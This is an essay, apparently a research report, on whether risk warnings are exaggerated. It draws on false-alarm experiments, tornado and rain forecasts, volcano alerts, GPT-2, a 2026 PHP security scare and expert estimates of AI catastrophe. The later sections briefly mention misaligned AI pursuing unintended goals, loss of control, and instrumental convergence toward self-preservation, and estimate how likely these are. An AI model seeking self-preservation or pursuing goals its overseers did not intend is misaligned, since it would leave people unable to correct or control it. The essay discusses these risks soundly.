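| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

People who had lived through many false alarms offered about 8% less for protection against a danger that was now real. This cry-wolf effect was small, a fifth of a standard deviation. False alarms from the first three seasons reduced offers about as much as those from the last three, so the effect did not fade within the game. These participants still offered more when the stated probability was higher. Misses raised offers, apparently because people who had seen them concluded that the danger was generally greater than the forecasts implied.

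The participants discounted inflated warnings far less than the models in the previous section would predict. The forecasts' design implies that a warning meant an average risk of about 44% in the false-alarm group and 73% in the accurate group. Someone who knew this and wanted only to maximize average winnings would have offered about 145 points less after a warning than a similar person in the accurate group. The actual difference was 25 points, about a sixth of that. However, participants had only nine seasons to learn from, and a typical participant had seen only about four false alarms and three warnings that came true.

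This result suggests that people who hear exaggerated warnings would keep buying a lot of protection for some time, much more than people who saw no warning, but much of it would be wasted. When the real risk was between 15% and 40%, full protection was worth about 138 points on average, and the accurate group already offered more than that without a warning. In this game, at least, honest forecasts of moderate risks did not leave people underprotected.

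Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also used a computer that had no motive to mislead. Participants could blame its errors on a bad climate model, but they might react more strongly to a person who believed the probability was 15% and said it was 60%. None of the experiments described so far had a human adviser who exaggerated like this, let alone one whose listeners found out.

### When listeners know that some sources are alarmist

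Listeners sometimes know that some of their information comes from people who always raise the alarm. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, put 207 people in this situation. Participants would lose $20 if they drew a black ball, and could pay $5 to insure against the loss. Before deciding, they got a hint from a cartoon gremlin that the computer picked at random from a group. Some gremlins told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white". Participants knew how many of each were in the group, but not which one had spoken. A gremlin that always says "black" plays the role of the biased adviser in Morris's model, who warns whatever the evidence.

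Alarmists in the group barely reduced compliance with warnings. After hearing "black", 83% of participants bought insurance when every gremlin was truthful, and 81% did so when some always said "black" and none always said "white". Buying insurance was usually sensible, since the risk after such a warning was still above 25%, the level at which insurance became worthwhile. But participants didn't discount the warning enough, and overestimated the risk by an average of 16 percentage points, when its true average was 51%.

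The alarmists did more harm to trust in reassurance. When the other gremlins in a group were all truthful, only a truthful gremlin could say "white", so a ball called "white" was certainly safe. Yet 28% of participants bought insurance, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were truthful. In Morris's model, listeners trust reassurance because no alarmist would give it. These participants seem to have noticed only that the group was unreliable. If the public reasons the same way, exaggerating one danger could make people less likely to believe anyone who says that another has passed.

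Ugarov and colleagues also asked participants how much they would pay for a hint. Suppose the ball is black 10% of the time. Over 100 rounds, hints that raise a false alarm in 20% of safe rounds cause 18 needless insurance purchases, costing $90. Hints that miss 20% of black balls leave participants uninsured in two rounds, and each time they lose $15 more than the insurance would have cost, or $30 in total. A 20% false alarm rate is three times as costly as a 20% miss rate when the event is this rare, but misses cost three times as much as false alarms when the ball is black half the time.

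Participants mostly failed to make this distinction. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), they paid about 61 cents too much for hints whose only errors were false alarms, and they paid about 44 cents too little when black balls were more common. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people use a rule of thumb that treats the two kinds of error alike. Someone choosing a warning system for a rare disaster may therefore accept more false alarms than are worthwhile. They may not tolerate those false alarms later, though, because participants in this experiment only read about the error rates in advance, whereas those in the British game experienced false alarms and became less willing to pay.

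### Words and numbers

Honest forecasters can also seem wrong when an event they called unlikely happens. In Jenkins, Harris and Lark's *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert said that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometers, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or used both expressions. Participants rated their trust in the expert and how knowledgeable the expert seemed, then did so again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometers.

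The expert lost credibility in every version, least with "20% likelihood" and most with "unlikely". Credibility fell significantly more with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. In later experiments, ranges such as "10–30%" preserved credibility as well as single figures did.

One reason may be that people take "unlikely" to mean almost "it won't happen". In experiments, people who saw a chart of past outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. A warner who thinks a disaster is 20% likely and calls it "unlikely" may therefore lead people to underestimate the risk, misleading them as badly as one who exaggerates it.

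The volcano experiment tested a miss. An earlier conference paper on the same question, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, also tested the reverse case, in which a "likely" event does not happen. People again judged a numerical forecast less incorrect than one in words. This gives honest warners a practical reason to state numbers, though numbers would protect a dishonest warner just as well.

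### Warners who keep quiet

The experiments so far concern listeners, but Caviola and colleagues studied people who might give warnings. In one of their ten studies, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences considered two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for, one severe but unlikely and the other less severe but likely. They worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely risk (an average rating of 3.56, against 2.96). Similarly, in another study, 498 elected local officials in the United States preferred anonymity more when the financial loss they were warning about was large but unlikely.

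This fear has some basis, since even judges and lawyers rated a decision to warn as less justified when the disaster had not happened. People are also more reluctant to warn when they would be alone in doing so or when the risk is speculative, and both would have been true for someone who warned early of an AI catastrophe.

Participants also considered a warner more trustworthy and less to blame after a disaster failed to happen if the warning had said how likely it was. Of the ten studies' findings, this is the closest to a test of giving an honest 5% against an inflated 30%. It favors stating a probability but does not compare the two figures.

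These findings suggest that understatement is a real bias, like exaggeration, but the evidence is indirect. Participants only imagined what they would do, and many who say they would hesitate might still speak up in a real emergency. The researchers measured fear of blame and willingness to warn, but did not test whether experts who do speak give a lower risk estimate than they believe, which would be the opposite of precautionary exaggeration.

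When some experts stay silent, a danger can also sound more likely than experts as a whole think it is. Suppose eight of ten experts put a risk at 5% and two put it at 50%, for an average of 14%. If both of the most worried experts speak but only two of the others do, the public hears estimates that average 27.5%, although nobody has exaggerated. Caviola and colleagues found that people are more willing to warn once others have, and in their simulation the experts who thought the risk most likely could start a cascade of warnings. The public may therefore hear mainly from the most alarmed experts early in a debate. The researchers recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously, which in this example might also bring in the other six estimates.

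## What people do after false weather warnings

American tornado warnings are the closest thing to a natural experiment on false alarms. The National Weather Service issues one when a tornado seems imminent or has already formed, and advises people in the area to shelter at once. In about three of every four cases, no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. The forecasters are honest but uncertain, and their false alarm ratio varies from county to county, so researchers can compare how people respond in places where the same agency has been wrong more or less often.

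Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked at whether tornadoes kill more people where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned people within about a month of a storm to ask what they had done. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people online about how they had responded to an earlier tornado.

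| Study | Evidence | Where the local false alarm ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornadoes, 1986–2004 | More deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people in 17 counties, 2008–2010 | Fewer people took shelter |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, 2016 | No detectable difference in protective action |

### Deaths, shelter and memory

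Simmons and Sutter found that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Their regression controlled for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came, but they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. If some storms are both hard to forecast and hard for residents to see coming, areas with many such storms would have more false alarms and more deaths even if everyone took warnings equally seriously.

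Trainor and colleagues asked respondents directly about their behavior. The correlations they report imply that about 37% took shelter, 47% looked for more information or protected their property, and 16% did nothing. In their model, raising the false-alarm ratio by ten percentage points cuts the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%. Across the whole sample, this would lower the share who sheltered from 37% to roughly 31%.

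Yet these people had little idea what the false alarm ratio was. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Once other factors were in the model, the actual ratio predicted whether people acted, but their perception of it did not. The actual ratio did not predict their perception either.

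This might be because experience shapes people's habits without their keeping count. Trust in local weather providers was also slightly lower in counties with higher false alarm ratios. But the 804 interviews covered only 17 counties, which give at most 17 different ratios, so almost any other difference between those counties could be mistaken for an effect of false alarms. The researchers also included the year of the storm in each county's ratio, so when the storm produced no tornado, as happened in two of the 17 cases, it raised the ratio and also gave residents less reason to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

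Respondents in the southeastern surveys were even further off, estimating the false alarm ratio at 39% on average when the average for their counties was about 87%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings a county had received predicted whether people had acted.

A shortage of respondents alone does not explain this null result. Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that the odds of taking any protective action fall by about 18% for every ten-point increase in the ratio, but the margins of error in the southeastern surveys allow a fall of at most about 6%.

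Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. This is odd if both answers measure how good people think the warnings are. Perhaps both reflect attention, since people who follow warnings closely would notice more false alarms, think better of the forecasters and act more often.

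People's accounts of their own reactions are mostly reassuring. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. They reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. When asked why they had not acted in the past, respondents chose "I did not believe the storm was a threat" 1,341 times and "I did not believe the alert was accurate" 459 times. They also answered 868 times that previous experience indicated they were not in danger, which may reflect the cry-wolf effect.

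### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things. Deaths depend on the small number of people directly in a tornado's path, so a change in behavior too small for a survey to detect could still cause deaths. Reports made within a month of a storm are probably more reliable than memories of a tornado that may have struck years earlier.

About 30% of the southeastern respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false. Because so many false-alarm ratios were near the maximum, the surveys provide little evidence about what happens when a ratio rises from, for example, 50% to 75%. Trainor and colleagues drew their counties from across the country, but interviewed people before most had emergency alerts on their phones.

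A county's false alarm ratio is also a poor measure of what its residents have experienced. The southeastern counties averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. At that rate, a county with a 75% ratio would have had about two more warned tornadoes in five years than a county with a 90% ratio, and most of its residents would have seen neither.

A correct tornado warning can also look like a false alarm to people the tornado misses. Until October 2007 the agency warned whole counties, though a tornado damages only a small part of one. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that the newer warnings, which follow the storm's path, would cover 70% to 75% less area. Even so, most people who shelter from a real tornado never see it, so nearly every warning looks like a false alarm to them, whatever their county's official false alarm ratio.

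Errors of this kind tend to hide real effects, so the southeastern surveys are weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than their size suggests. Together, the studies suggest that a modest effect on behavior is more likely than none, but they give little reason to expect people to stop responding altogether. Even in Trainor and colleagues' sample, where the effect looks large, most people took some action when a warning came.

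Researchers draw different lessons for forecasters. Lim and colleagues advise them to issue a warning when they are undecided. Simmons and Sutter calculated that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm, so accepting more of one to reduce the other would not save lives. In practice, the agency has moved toward fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes forecasters adopting a higher threshold for warnings and missing more tornadoes as a result.

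Forecasters could also explain their false alarms. People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, according to PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre. When Trainor and colleagues wrote, the Weather Service had no way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or why. In their survey, 35% of people defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and a few spoke of being lied to. Another 41% defined it as a reasonable warning that did not come true. If an agency explained its errors, more people might take the second view, though in this survey the definition people gave did not predict whether they took action.

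### The wet bias

Unlike these tornado forecasters, rain forecasters at The Weather Channel, an American cable network and website, were exaggerating. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 places with rainfall records from November 2004 to January 2006. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained about 270 times, or 5.5% of the time. If those forecasts had been accurate, it would have rained nearly 1,000 times.

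Forecasters call this tendency a wet bias, and it was worst for small probabilities. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were accurate enough to take at face value, but those of 30% and below mostly overstated the risk. This pattern would fit a forecaster who worries that the audience will ignore a small number. The overstatement is also close in size to the AI researcher's exaggeration from 5% to 30%.

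Silver (2012), quoted by Econlib, says that the Weather Channel deliberately overstated the chance of rain and was willing to admit it. Viewers curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, told Silver that without the bias "we'd probably be in trouble".

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, offer a more mechanical explanation. The channel's forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than entering probabilities directly. Software then adjusted the probability, and it apparently treated all chances below 30% as roughly the same. Both accounts may be right, since a company that benefits from an error has little reason to fix it. The wet bias is therefore a real case of deliberate overstatement, but not a purely precautionary one, because the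 channel wanted to avoid viewers' anger as well as keep them dry.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined later forecasts, from 2008 to 2010. The channel's overstatement for the next day had shrunk from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warmer half of the year, but had grown from 1.4 to 3.2 in the colder half. In the western states, it rained about 16% of the time when the channel forecast a 20% chance, according to a supplementary table that pools all forecasts from one to nine days ahead. They did not re-examine same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been greatest.

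If the wet bias reduced trust in The Weather Channel, the loss is hard to find. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026*, a May poll of 2,102 American adults, the channel was the most trusted of 48 news outlets, as it had been every year since 2022. The share who called it trustworthy was 50 points higher than the share who called it untrustworthy, compared with 26 points for PBS, which came second. Silver had publicized the bias a decade before the first of these polls.

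A poll cannot show how much people would trust the channel if its forecasts had always been unbiased. Its rivals in the ranking are mostly news organizations that report on politics, which a weather channel can easily outrank. Most viewers have probably never heard of the bias, and few would have noticed it themselves. If the chance of rain were really 20%, 20 dry days in a row after such forecasts would happen about once in 87 tries. If it were 5.5%, this would happen about one time in three. Anyone who kept a tally for a few weeks could have become suspicious, but hardly anyone does that. The wet bias is good evidence that people can overlook exaggeration for years when each error is trivial, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they discover an exaggeration that mattered to them.

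The bias toward forecasting rain also led some viewers to make worse decisions. Anyone who cancels a picnic when the chance of rain reaches 15% would have canceled on days when it was really about 5%.

### Volcanoes and the cost of a miss

Rain forecasters can expect more complaints for a miss than for a false alarm, and volcanologists may face the same imbalance with lives at stake. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tested computer forecasts against the records of five volcanoes and calculated the losses that acting on them would have avoided. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the paper assumes that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million disaster. A miss then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. At Mount Ontake in Japan,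 where 63 people died in 2014, the forecasts would have produced 40 false alarms and still cut losses by about 90%.

That calculation assumes that people act on every alert, even after many false alarms. If only half the hikers on Ontake had heeded the correct alert, and the false alarms had cost just as much, the saving would have been about 40% instead of 90%. It would have disappeared only if compliance had fallen to about 10%. Ontake is also a favorable case, because officials can close a trail without persuading each hiker of the danger.

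Ardid and colleagues argue that missed eruptions do more lasting damage to an institution's reputation than false alarms do. They contrast the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe, which people later judged justified although the feared eruption never came, with the failures to warn before the eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, Ontake and Whakaari, which all brought enduring criticism. These are a few prominent cases rather than measurements of trust, and the missed eruptions killed people, which would provoke criticism whatever the forecasters' earlier record.

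The comparison also mixes trust with action. Lim and colleagues cite a survey by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service. But in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, people offered more for protection after misses and less after false alarms. A miss may therefore reduce trust in the forecaster but make the public more careful, while a false alarm can reduce both trust and caution.

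Caviola and colleagues found a fear of blame for false alarms, which seems to conflict with the volcanologists' experience. The difference probably depends on whose job it is to warn. The public holds a monitoring agency responsible if it fails to warn, but few people would blame an individual scientist for not announcing a 5% risk. Agencies therefore have a selfish reason to warn too much, while independent experts have a selfish reason to warn too little.

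Ardid and colleagues recommend presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions of an eruption. People would then have less reason to count a quiet day as a failure. In their reconstruction for Whakaari, such alerts would have been in force on 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the fatal eruption. Tornado forecasters already issue similar alerts, called watches, when conditions could produce a tornado. *Tornadoes Without Warning* (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 Tennessee tornado that struck without a warning, although forecasters had issued a watch.

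### Dangers that have never happened

Weather and volcanoes are poor stand-ins for an unprecedented danger such as an AI catastrophe. One difference is the burden of responding. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. That is less than an hour per person each year, and many people did not interrupt what they were doing. Slowing the development of AI could be a far greater burden and last much longer, so people who forgive a wasted half hour in the basement may not forgive a false warning about AI.

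Weather forecasters also get regular chances to show the public they were right. About one tornado warning in four comes true, and the damage is on television the same evening. Someone who warns of an unprecedented disaster gets no such chances on the main prediction.

Trust in the source matters too. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the actual rate. The Weather Channel is one of the few outlets that both Democrats and Republicans trust more than they distrust. Experts who warn about a new technology start without that trust, and they have opponents who will keep count of their errors.

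A closer parallel is the siren in Carnation, Washington, which is meant to warn residents if a dam upstream fails. The dam has never failed, but the siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether it was real. This is only one account, but 55% of Lim and colleagues' respondents similarly said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting. With a tornado, that may take a minute at the window or on a phone. If nobody has seen the danger before, experts may disagree about what to look for, and people who wait for confirmation could wait until it is too late to act.

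## Have warnings about AI been exaggerated?

Some warnings about AI name a harm and a time, so anyone can compare them with what happened. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI warned that people might misuse its language model GPT-2, and in October 2026 security experts prepared for mass attacks on websites that use the programming language PHP. Nobody can yet check a warning that AI may wipe out humanity. The best evidence of whether such warnings are exaggerated is how they compare with other experts' estimates and whether the people giving them believe what they say.

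### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in fluent prose. The company published only a small version at first, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions one at a time and watched for misuse. In November it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

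OpenAI called its delay of the full GPT-2 release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Headlines described the model as "too dangerous to release", and critics still cited it years later as a case of crying wolf. But OpenAI had warned about spam and fabricated news, and had not said that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe.

The warning was probably still too pessimistic about this model. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized version, so for about three months anyone could have misused such a model without OpenAI's help. Three months is a short test, though, and a nine-month delay did little harm, so OpenAI could have been right to wait even if it thought serious misuse unlikely. The damage to its reputation was greater, because people remembered the headline but forgot the caveats.

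### The PHP scare

About 70% of websites run on PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use the bugs to break into servers. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts and released them to everyone on October 21.

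Rumors of the flaws got out first. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), named after the flaws' nickname, collected that day's warnings. The security company Malwarebytes told website owners to update at once and to consider going offline until they had. The next day, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Japanese banks had gone offline. By then the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed.

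Greig (2026) explains in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that most of the attack code in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers shuffle the layout of their memory, which makes bugs of this type much harder to exploit. By October 26 the only confirmed break-ins were on decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract attackers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. So the feared mass attacks did not arrive that month, but skilled attackers did use the flaws against chosen targets.

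A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, and Whittaker gives the secret distribution of fixes some of the credit. But on October 22 more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running vulnerable versions and only about 1 million had a fixed one, according to figures Greig quotes. The largest hosts matter more than this count suggests, but with roughly 2% of services fixed, precautions cannot be the main reason the rest escaped in the first days. The attacks were harder to carry out than many people had expected.

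Whittaker admits he expected a wave of mass hacks, so his error was sincere. Malwarebytes described what a successful attacker "could" do, which is a worst-case estimate, but readers may have taken it as a forecast. Security companies gain customers when people are afraid, but nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them claimed more than it believed. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each withdrew a report linking a successful attack to the flaws within days of making it. American and British leaders were much slower to correct their claims about Iraq.

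The security analyst Adrian Sanabria came closest to defending the hype, writing that defenders had "lucked out" so far and hoping the excitement had won them the support they needed to install urgent fixes. That is a reasonable hope, since updating a server is cheap and a break-in can be ruinous. But the same fear also prompted the decision to take a bank offline, which costs much more. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is too early to tell whether administrators will respond more slowly to the next warning.

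### Forecasts of AI progress

Many warnings about AI depend on the claim that it is improving fast, which is easy to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. The largest underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The table gives some of the forecasts that were too low.

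| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
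| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open math problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests in the table were more optimistic than most but still far too low. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

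The fastest predictions of AI progress were somewhat too fast. Todd estimates that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes extremely powerful. Anyone who repeated such predictions word for word exaggerated a little, but people who dismissed them as hype were much further off.

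Todd chose which forecasts to grade, including his own, so his verdict needs a check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group of forecasters and reaches a more favorable verdict. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on most other tests too. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they underestimated AI by 20 percentage points. Forecasters therefore often underestimated AI, but not always, and one ability they underestimated was hacking, which had worried people during the PHP scare. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

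### Why fast progress does not confirm the danger

An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe combines several judgments. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass humans at nearly everything within ten years, a 20% chance that people lose control of it if it does, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they lose control. Multiplying these gives 5%. If such an AI then arrives, the first number rises to 100% and the estimate doubles to 10%, though the other two numbers are still guesses.

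A second person might agree about everything except the chance of losing control, which they put at 1%. Their estimate rises from 0.25% to 0.5%. The two people's estimates differed by a factor of 20 before the AI arrived and still do. Both people predicted the progress equally well, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

Fast progress undercuts one common reason for not worrying about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Anyone who gave a low estimate of the risk because they thought the technology was far away should now raise it. The forecasts give people much less reason to raise their estimates if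 they think powerful AI will be easy to control.

Someone who warns about AI may also earn some general trust by forecasting well. But company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, and they include people with very different hopes and fears about where AI will lead.

### How far apart the experts are

Field cites one AI researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. But much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, meaning that after each round the experts saw the others' anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

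The experts estimated that, if governments and companies take no new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With sensible, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, the chance was about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them. But a "catastrophe" here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable harm to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would count even if it killed nobody.

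In September 2026, Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The table compares his estimate with others.

| Who | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the Delphi study, on AI with dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |
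| Forecasting tournaments | A far larger catastrophe (800 million deaths in one of them) | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Forecasters in a 2023 tournament report | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate | Human extinction caused by AI | No date given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |

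Hubinger's figure is more than three times what the tournament forecasters expected for the whole century. People who study AI risk for a living may be more worried than others because worried people choose that work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be unusually concerned, that the volunteers rated only the risks they specialized in, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI progress in Todd's comparison. If their low estimates of extinction assumed slow progress, those estimates should now be higher.

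Experts also disagree about whether others exaggerate the risks. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' average agreement with that statement was 1.57, and industry professionals' was 3.57. But 77% of all respondents also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since the two percentages add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents held both views.

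Field found that the least concerned people also knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but some people may know little about AI safety because they find the idea silly and so seldom read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not represent the profession.

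### What would prove exaggeration

This disagreement doesn't show that anyone is inflating their estimate, since a wrong estimate can be sincere. Proof that a researcher exaggerated as a precaution would be a private estimate lower than the public one, such as an email telling a colleague 3% a week after telling a reporter 20%. The archives of the Cold War and the Iraq inquiries contain this kind of evidence about what officials believed. For living AI researchers, there are only partial substitutes.

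Anonymous surveys are one test of whether experts exaggerate AI risk. The experts in the Delphi study gave high estimates anonymously, so they were not doing it for fame or to please an employer. But an expert who wants governments to act as a precaution could still inflate an anonymous answer. A better test would be to ask the same people the same question in public and in private.

Insiders can also report what their colleagues say in private. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". If he is right, the builders' public warnings match their private fears. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him. But Coxon wanted to persuade people, and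 he did not say how likely his colleagues thought such a catastrophe was.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Axios reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, takes the second view in a mild form. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that an industry spending enormous sums must persuade investors and customers that its product is very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. He grants that the risks can be real and says the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. A warning could therefore be accurate and still be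 good advertising, so his argument gives listeners a reason to check the warnings but no reason to think them false.

A harsher version came from AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, months before Coxon resigned. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophe so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He contrasts them with the tobacco industry, which defended itself by demanding more research. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new models in March 2023, and none of them paused. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warnings in September 2023 and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

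The failure to pause is the best evidence here that some warners do not mean what they say, but it is weak, because a company that truly feared AI might keep going if it expected its rivals to continue. Saeri and colleagues describe the same trap, in which a developer that slows down bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit. The order of events in Brussels does not show that one caused the other. The warnings can also lead to proposals that would hurt the companies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

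In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. This is a fair point, since being good at building AI models doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies will fare. But Ball also says that the industry itself imposed the story of extinction, and his own examples count against this because they include warnings from outside the industry. Among them are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and a 2025 book by two members of a research institute that wants to stop the AI companies.

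The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with an essay titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Coxon had said that AI could do this, not that it would, and both Coxon's claim and Marcus's title are true if the chance is, say, 2%. The title is a useful correction for anyone who took Coxon's claim as a forecast. Marcus's own record on AI is mixed. In 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI has since made, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

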